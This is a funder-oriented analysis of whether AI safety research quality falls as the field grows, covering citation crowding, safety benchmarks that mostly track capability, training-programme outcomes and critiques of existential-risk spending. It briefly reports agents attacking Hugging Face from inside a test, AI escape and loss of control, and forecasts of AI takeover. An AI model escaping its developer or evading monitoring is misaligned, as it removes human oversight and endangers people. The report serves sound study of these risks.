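Nobody has measured whether AI safety research has become better or worse as the field has grown. Many of the field's tests of AI systems do not measure what their names suggest, but leading companies use some of these tests too, so newcomers can't be the only cause. For a funder, the most important question is whether new people add more than they take away from everyone else's work, because average quality can fall a long way while the field achieves more.

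### Average quality and total output

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each produce 10 units of useful work a year, or 1,000 units in all. Then 200 less able people join, and each produces 4 units. The average falls from 10 units to 6, but the total rises to 1,800, because the first 100 researchers still produce as much as before.

The total falls only if each newcomer reduces other people's output by more than the 4 units he or she produces.

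| Output each newcomer costs others | Output of the first 100 | Output of the 200 newcomers | Total | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 6.0 |
| 2 units | 600 | 800 | 1,400 | 4.7 |
| 4 units | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 5 units | 0 | 800 | 800 | 2.7 |

Newcomers take up mentors' time and publish papers that readers must sort through to find the good ones. If they accept weak evidence, other people may build on wrong results. A careless public warning can also make officials less willing to listen to a careful one.

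The amount of work lost to mentoring depends on how productive the mentors are. If supervising one junior takes a tenth of a mentor's year, a mentor who would otherwise produce 10 units of work loses 1. One who would otherwise produce 50 loses 5, which is more than the junior adds that year. The loss may still be worthwhile if the junior later becomes a mentor.

A higher total doesn't show that the growth was worth paying for, either. Each salary paid for 10 units of work before the growth, but each additional salary pays for only 4 in the first row and 2 in the second.

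The case for admitting many people is stronger if a few of them produce most of the value. Suppose each entrant has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceptional. A field that admits 100 people then has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one exceptional person. If it admits another 200, each with only a 1 in 300 chance, the field's chance rises to 81 percent. The additional entrants are worse on average, but one exceptional person among them could be worth more than all the others together. This benefit depends on other researchers noticing that person's work, which may be harder in a crowded field.

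### Whether a large field still notices new ideas

The best evidence on crowding comes from *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021). Chu and Evans analysed 90.6 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They expected new ideas to struggle in large fields because overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and because so many new ideas compete at once that none gradually builds up attention.

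The citation data fit this theory. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

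Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it built on. The table shows their estimates of the share of papers that are disruptive, and each share multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Share that are disruptive | Number | Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
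| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers keeps rising as a field grows, even though their share of all papers falls steeply. A field that grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 produces about four times as many of them. Another tenfold growth, to 100,000, adds only two thirds more, so nearly all the additional effort is wasted if such papers are the goal.

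The AI safety field is at the small end of this range. If each of its 1,100 to 3,000 people wrote one paper a year, it would publish about that many papers. The true number could be lower, because most papers have several authors, or higher, because many academics outside the count also write about safety. Even a field several times as large would be in the part of the table where the total still rises quickly. However, safety researchers also want the attention of other AI researchers, and artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in the data, so a safety paper may get a fair reading within the field and still go unnoticed by the engineers who could use it.

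The pattern may also have other causes. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether young fields try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. They still find an effect of field size after accounting for the passage of time, but they can't rule out this explanation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, even though the field kept advancing during that time.

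Chu and Evans found that experienced researchers, like newcomers, cite established papers more often when their field is large. The crowding therefore comes from the volume of papers, and a field that admitted only excellent people would have the same problem if its members published as much.

The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) describes the theory as plausible but makes an exception for advances that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. If that is right, a safety technique with a convincing test could spread quickly in a field of any size, while a new theory of how AI systems might fail would have more trouble spreading. The effect of growth on AI safety would then depend heavily on whether the field's tests are convincing.

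### Safety tests that measure something else

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and reasoning. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

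The capability score accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests, so a typical capability test correlates with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. Several safety benchmarks have correlations with the score close to that.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI systems that surpass people | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
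| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Absence of stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting prompts that people write to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that "around half" of safety benchmarks closely track capability. Their tables support this. Of 26 results, 12 show a correlation above 0.4, their cutoff for a low correlation. Two more benchmarks, mentioned only in the text, bring the count to 14 of 28.

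A high correlation means that developers will probably raise the score anyway by building larger models, so a grant for raising it may pay for something that would have happened without the grant. Some of this work may still help, such as a method that makes one particular model more truthful. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Negative correlations are perhaps the most useful for a funder, since they identify problems that grew worse as models became more capable.

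Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present progress in capability as progress in safety, and they suggest three causes: readers assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. Only the third becomes more tempting as funding grows. The study covers one set of models at one time, so we can't tell from it whether the share of poor benchmarks rose as the field grew.

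Later studies have found further faults. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. The paper points out that "bias" covers several distinct things, which may be why the bias benchmarks disagree. If so, a buyer can infer little about the other kinds of bias from a single bias score.

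The same study shows how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The study found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

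Safety tests for AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues examined four of them in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). One, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. Another, AgentHarm, gives a good safety score to a model that tries to do harm and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

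Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion. With seven models, they found an apparently strong trade-off between these two benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), and a team in a hurry to publish could easily have stopped there. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

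Poor tests also create problems for other researchers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the published code of 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39 percent of it ran without changes. Teams that repair the rest in different ways may get results that can't be compared. Researchers were more likely to adopt a benchmark if its authors were prominent and its code ran, but the general quality of the code made no clear difference. So reputation already affects which work gets attention in AI safety, even though the field is far smaller than the ones where Chu and Evans found the strongest effects.

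The rest of AI research has these problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Much of the problem in AI safety therefore probably comes from the wider field, and would exist even if safety research had grown slowly. But it is more serious in safety research, because a developer who trusts a misleading safety score may release a dangerous system.

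### Whether newcomers choose easy problems

A field can have accurate tests and still work on the wrong things. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers choose easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives, and that the field rewards them for it. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He had hoped that alignment research would mature and speed up, but he has more or less given up that hope.

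Fast growth could push the field further towards short, low-risk projects. A ten-week fellowship favours projects that produce results in that time, and newcomers who need a job or another grant soon after have good reason to choose them. Experienced researchers with secure funding can spend a year on a problem that may lead nowhere. As the share of newcomers rises, more of the field's work comes from people who can't take that risk.

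The best reply is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which problems are important. For years, some language researchers argued that neural networks learned only surface patterns and missed the real nature of language. Neural networks then overtook the methods those critics preferred. Work on problems with quick feedback may likewise lead to the hard ones. A researcher who starts with the hardest question may have no way to discover a mistake.

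People in the field disagree about which error is more common. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found no consensus on what mistakes the field had made. One of the most common answers was that the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, which is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's complaint. Another was that it had too little independent thought, which supports him. McLean could not get an interview with anyone from MIRI, an institute several of the experts criticised.

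Ren and colleagues side with the critics of theory. They found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks tracked capability, and they think using alignment theory to set priorities is counterproductive. But they also advise researchers to leave aside problems that larger models will solve and concentrate on those that will remain, which is advice Wentworth could accept. The dispute is mostly over whether measurement or argument is better at finding the problems that will remain. Measurement alone isn't enough, because researchers cannot yet test the systems they fear most.

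Wentworth is probably right about the incentives, but his claim about the large majority is a judgement, and nobody has classified the field's work well enough to check it. The question is more pressing now that agents like those of Chen and colleagues can work on problems that a program can score, because another junior researcher will soon add least on those problems.

### What the careers of fellows show

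The most common evidence that training programmes work is the share of their alumni who stay in the field, such as the 80 percent that MATS reports. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that 10 percent of the same alumni founded an AI safety organisation. It also cites data compiled from several programmes that also give about 80 percent, though the person who compiled them doubts their reliability. The review predicts lower figures for short or remote programmes.

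These numbers show that MATS alumni find work, but they don't measure how good the work is. In the example at the start, all 200 newcomers stay in every row of the table, including the row in which the total falls. A fellow who does weak research for ten years counts as a success, and one who leaves after realising they have no talent for it counts as a failure. The share who stay also depends on how much money employers have. It could rise in 2027 simply because funders gave so much in 2026, and the share who start organisations could rise because funders are looking for founders.

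Many fellows might also have joined the field without the programme. A 2024 report by MATS suggests that it made a large difference to its alumni's careers, but this doesn't measure the quality of their research. A better test would compare fellows who were only just accepted with applicants who only just missed a place. Experienced researchers could read both groups' work three years later without knowing who wrote it. Since the two groups should be about equally able, any difference in quality would mostly be due to the fellowship.

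### What a funder could track

A funder could measure the quality of the field's work by drawing a random sample each year and asking experienced researchers to rate it without telling them who wrote it. Each sample should include some work from earlier years, to show whether the raters' standards have changed. If two researchers rated each of 200 pieces of work and spent five hours on each rating, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the ratings would cost $300,000, or 0.03 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The 2,000 hours of experienced researchers' time, about one person's working year, would be harder to spare than the money.

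Such ratings would help separate average quality from total output. If the average rating fell by 20 percent while the amount of work doubled, total usefulness would rise by 60 percent, assuming that work rated twice as high is twice as useful. Other measures could show whether newcomers are burdening the rest of the field.

| What to track | Sign of decline |
|---|---|
| Mentors' own research | It falls, and few of their juniors become mentors |
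| Attempts to repeat published results | More of them fail |
| Code published with new benchmarks | Less than 39 percent runs without changes |
| New benchmarks' correlation with capability | More than half have a correlation above 0.4 |
| Subjects of new grants | More go to problems that larger models already handle better |
| Use of results by AI developers and governments | They adopt fewer results for each $10 million spent |
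| Authors of the most useful work | Hardly any joined in the past three years |

The last row tests the argument for a wide intake. If recent arrivals produce some of the field's best work, a fall in average quality is acceptable. If they produce almost none of it after several years, the field is either not attracting exceptional people or not noticing them.

A funder can collect some of this evidence by changing the terms of its grants. It could require anyone who builds a safety benchmark to report how closely the scores correlate with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend. It could also pay a second team to repeat the most influential results, and fund some newcomers for two or three years so they can attempt problems that are unlikely to yield quick results.

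## Weighing the case that the risk does not justify the spending

Problems of growth and quality matter only if existential risk from AI deserves the money. Some critics think the danger is small, or far enough away for society to wait. Others think averting it is worth less than supporters claim, or that safety work barely reduces it. These arguments give donors good reason to compare AI safety with global health before giving, but they do not show that governments should spend nothing. The best-known critics want more research on the risks of AI, though a different kind of research.

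### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes the fullest case that the danger is overstated. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it and also oppose basing policy on probabilities of catastrophe, expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to change the world about as gradually. A new AI method has little effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them, a process known as diffusion. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, with 40 percent of American adults using it by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

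Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would therefore fail long before anyone gave it power. A deceptive system might pass the early tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

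Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how capable an AI system is from how much power it has. Much of the AI safety field tries to give very capable systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit such systems' power through restricted access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They would also spend more on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Better email filters and stricter checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, for example, protect against both criminals who use AI and AI systems that nobody controls.

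The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports spending on AI safety more than it first appears to, since astronomers could settle the question only because someone had paid for telescopes.

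Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on risks, especially on neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI, and they do not ask for less money overall. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. In November 2025 its writers joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which says that alignment is unsolved and that research on it, including interpretability, is important. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he was glad that people were studying existential threats. A funder who accepted their whole view would stop paying for work that is useful only if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) arrives soon, but would keep funding much of the rest.

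### What changed in 2026

The two authors restated their position in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point out that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk and describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming.

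The same reasoning applies to loss of control, because an AI system that escaped from its developer would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work. An article from the University of Sydney attributes the attack to a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and says it shows no sign of an emerging superintelligence. That is a fair account of the cause, but it gives little support to the normal-technology view, which depends on companies keeping their systems under control.

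A stronger challenge to that view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In November 2026, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* by a writer who works at OpenAI, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study just before selling shares to the public, and removed the most useful evidence from the published version. Other sceptics observed that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster than its models'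 abilities.

Even if the finding is right, progress can speed up without becoming runaway. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI systems were leading, Narayanan argued that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. But he acknowledged that humans could lose control if AI systems developed their successors in a closed loop, without people involved.

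The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore makes it harder to argue that the risk is negligible, but it does not refute the claim that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI methods improved very quickly, because the limits they describe on AI's spread lie outside the laboratory. A sceptic can reasonably keep the earlier low value of 1 percent for the risk, and removing a risk of that size is still worth $34 trillion to Americans alive today.

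### Waiting for warning signs

A funder might accept that the risk is real but distant, and still prefer to wait. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the best argument for waiting in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They wrote it after leading researchers signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that people would see it coming.

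Richards and colleagues start from the ways one species has wiped out another: by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI systems now depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. To compete with people and survive without them, AI systems would need an economy in which machines did everything from mining metals to building power stations. To kill people directly on a large scale, they would need control of weapons of mass destruction. To damage the climate, they would need to use far more energy, and people would have to build the power supply. Each of these steps would be a visible checkpoint at which people could intervene. Until one of these checkpoints is closer, Richards and colleagues would put most of the money and attention into harms that already exist.

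They anticipate the reply that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it justifies any effort. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument would justify almost anything, including bombing data centres. This is a good objection to treating extinction as an infinite loss, but the $34 trillion figure is finite and comes from a 1 percent risk and the ordinary value of a statistical life.

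Richards and colleagues also observe that the world spends relatively little on stopping asteroids, because a large impact is unlikely. Chevalier's figures imply that, without any spending on defence, the chance of an asteroid killing everyone in the United States within ten years is about 2.4 in 100,000. But a 1 percent risk from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 136 in 100,000 per decade, more than 50 times as high.

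The checkpoints also cover only extinction. A permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe too, and it would not require automated mines. AI systems, or a small group of people using them, could depend on human workers and still control them. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need us, but that is little reassurance that humans would stay in charge. They do consider that an AI system might manipulate people into building what it needs, and they recommend public education and tools against deception.

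A funder who wants to wait for warning signs still has to pay people to look for them, because signs can go unnoticed. OpenAI's own researchers missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives two more examples of the danger of underreporting, an incident involving the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, both of which came to light later. Someone has to test AI systems, investigate incidents and watch for automation in weapons and industry, and much of that work belongs to the AI safety field.

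The strongest objection to waiting is that preparation takes time. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, assumes that governments will need years to build the necessary institutions, so they must start before dangerous systems exist. Research also takes years. The mostly sequential programme described earlier takes at least 4.5 years however many people join it, so three years' warning would not be enough.

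Waiting saves money if the danger never comes. A government that waits five years for a clear sign of danger, instead of spending $1 billion a year, saves $5 billion. At a 1 percent risk, waiting is the better choice only if starting five years earlier would remove less than 1/6,800 of the risk to Americans. Richards and colleagues could accept some early work on these terms, since they say research on existential risk should continue and object only to making it a global priority.

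### High background risk and the value of the future

Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. They value preventing extinction mostly for the sake of the people who would otherwise never live. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much that future is worth. He shows that reducing the risk in one century is less valuable if the risk is high in every century, because a civilisation that survives this century may still die in the next.

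In the simplest version of his model, humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and each century it survives is worth the same amount. Surviving this century secures one century of value, plus a chance of 1 − *r* of a second, a chance of (1 − *r*)² of a third, and so on:

1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1 / *r*.

The more dangerous a longtermist believes every century to be, the less there is to gain from making this one safer by a given amount. If the risk is 20 percent a century, surviving this one is worth five centuries in expectation. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.05 centuries, or five years of human life at its present scale, and even removing the whole 20 percent is worth only one century. If the risk were 0.01 percent a century, a reduction of one percentage point would be worth 100 centuries, although a risk that small could not be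 cut by a full percentage point.

A longtermist can avoid this result by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety. In the table, the risk is 20 percent a century until the danger passes.

| Future risk | Expected centuries gained by surviving this one | Value of lowering this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 | 5 years |
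| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% | 5.2 | 5 years |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.01% | 149 | 149 years |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.01% | 1,347 | 1,347 years |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 8,001 | 8,001 years |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1% | 81 | 81 years |

The dangerous period has to end soon, and the risk afterwards has to be extremely low. A fall from 20 percent to 1 percent would be a great achievement, but it would bring only about a hundredth of the value of a fall to 0.01 percent. Thorstad doubts that longtermists have good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall. For example, settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but perhaps not from hostile AI.

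He develops the point in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live on Earth over the next billion years. That reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. To achieve it, humanity must have at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, which requires an average risk per century below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the coming century, one in six, is about 90,000 times that.

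People who worry about AI have a better reply than most longtermists do. They can argue that a superintelligence with safe goals would guard humanity against pandemics, wars and other AI systems, so this century's risk from AI is the main obstacle to lasting safety. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that superintelligence is possible and that people could rely on it for thousands of years.

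Longtermists can also appeal to uncertainty. Suppose someone expects a 20 percent risk per century forever, but gives a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 percent after two centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 85 years, 17 times what it would be worth without that chance. The value could therefore still be very high under Thorstad's model, but almost all of it would depend on an unlikely case that nobody can test.

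His argument barely weakens the case for spending to protect people alive today, because a catastrophe this century would kill them regardless of what happens in the next. It matters most to donors who choose AI safety over other causes for the sake of future generations.

### Small effects and global health

Even a large risk justifies little spending if safety work barely changes it. The effect could be small for several reasons. Companies may develop the most useful methods without grants, because unreliable products do not sell. The important problems may be too hard to solve in time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no training method can reliably stop people from misusing a model, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is a marketer or a thief.

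A donor can compare such an effect with a proven health programme by calculating

cost per expected life saved = cost / (people at risk × probability × share of the risk removed).

The table applies this to a grant programme of $1 billion and a world population of 8 billion. It counts only people alive today.

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
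| 1 in 1,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 | $625 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $125,000 | $25,000 | $6,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.25 million | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | $12.5 million | $2.5 million | $625,000 |

In the table, AI safety costs less per life saved than GiveWell's recommended charities, at $5,000, only if the programme removes one part in 1,000 of the risk and the risk is at least 5 percent. To match the charities, $1 billion would have to remove one part in 400 of a 1 percent risk, one part in 2,000 of a 5 percent risk or one part in 8,000 of a 20 percent risk. The charities' figure also rests on much better evidence, since researchers can compare deaths in places with and without a malaria programme.

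In the low-effect case, spending $1 billion on AI safety removes one part in 100,000 of a 5 percent risk, which saves 4,000 lives in expectation. The same $1 billion would save 200,000 lives through global health, so a donor who believes those numbers should give to global health. But the American government, counting only its own population, would save 170 lives in expectation at about $6 million each, less than the $10 million it is prepared to spend to save a life. Low tractability can therefore be a good reason for a donor to refuse a grant that a government should make.

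Counting future people can reverse the donor's answer. If each century holds as many people as are alive today, a constant background risk of 20 percent per century makes the stakes five times as large. For a project that cuts a 5 percent risk by one part in 10,000, the cost per life saved then falls from $25,000 to $5,000, the same as GiveWell's. If lasting safety arrives after two centuries, the stakes are about 8,000 times as large, and even a project that cuts a 1 percent risk by one part in a million costs only about $1,600 per life. A donor who expects lasting safety, as the "time of perils" view does, can therefore justify almost any project that helps at all, while a donor who rejects that view has to find AI safety projects with a fairly large effect.

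Defenders of the field reply that nobody knows the effect is small. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that $1 billion achieves nothing and a 10 percent chance that it removes one part in 100 of the risk. The expected reduction is then one part in 1,000 of the risk. If the risk is 5 percent, the spending is twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the work raises the risk by one part in 100, the expected benefit halves and the two causes are equally cost-effective.

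The evidence so far does little to narrow the range. The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that safety research can change how small models behave, but nobody has shown how much such improvements lower the chance of a catastrophe. A sceptic about tractability should treat AI safety as unproven rather than ineffective.

### What each side would have to observe

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the belief in imminent superintelligence into claims about self-improvement, capability and how fast the world will change. Each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed, so a person can accept that AI will help build better AI but doubt that it will do so within a few years. Most of the disagreement is about speed, so this distinction helps in deciding what to look for.

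| Question | Reason to spend more on existential safety | Reason to spend less |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI spread? | Organisations hand it dangerous or important tasks soon after it can do them | It passes nearly every test, but organisations take decades to rely on it |
| Does AI improve itself? | It builds its successors without people, and progress keeps accelerating | It does nearly all research tasks, but progress accelerates only moderately |
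| Can people control it? | It defeats monitoring and access limits at well-run companies | Ordinary security measures prevent further incidents like the one at Hugging Face |
| Does safety work help? | Methods from today's models still work on far more capable ones | Methods fail on each new generation, or companies develop them without grants |

Narayanan and Kapoor have named some ways to test their view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the joint essay, they also accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply.

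Many other observations would not help decide between the two views. The joint essay reports agreement that the world will probably look much the same in early 2029, and that it would not be very surprising if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of that year. Such a failure would therefore be weak evidence for the sceptics. The AI 2027 authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so a funder who wanted to see all three pass would have to wait until the mid-2030s.

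The answer could also come much sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's study of Anthropic, and that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, a funder who waits for proof may get it too late to act on it.

No observation in the coming decade can show whether later centuries will be safe, so Thorstad's dispute with the longtermists will remain a matter of argument. A funder can avoid the dispute by asking whether a grant would be worth making for the benefit of people alive today.

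## Weighing the case that the field crowds out other concerns or does harm

A person can accept that the existential risk from AI is real and still think the AI safety field does damage. Critics say that it draws attention from harms AI already causes, that a few rich donors have too much control over it, and that some of its work speeds up AI or makes AI companies look more responsible than they are. Evidence about the public gives little support to the first charge, but nobody has tested well whether it is true of legislators. The other two charges are better founded, but they are mostly reasons to change what the field works on and who funds it, not to shrink it.

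### The charge of distraction

In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, hundreds of scientists and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Critics objected within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, said in June that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. A *Nature* editorial the same month, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

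In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. The argument works only if the talk causes these effects and the effects take something away from work on present harms.

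The paper finds no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the point about causes is sound.

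AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates harm from automated systems, took a more moderate position in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but reject artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. They accept that work on present dangers and work on future ones could in theory support each other, but argue that this becomes impossible when funders multiply a small probability by an almost infinite number of future people, because no present harm can then compete.

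Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy and make it harder for governments to cooperate, leaving them unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention.

Counting only people alive today avoids the almost infinite numbers, but Müller and Spielkamp would still object that no sum of money can express a violation of human rights. Their point about complicated causes is a good reason to fund some work on institutions, though they acknowledge that further research is needed to show that the bias exists.

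### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

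Participants then rated outcomes of AI, including immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings compared with those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
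| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Of the eight results, only the two in the first row and the +0.18 in the second differ clearly from zero after a correction for the number of tests. The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risk and, if anything, about immediate harms too.

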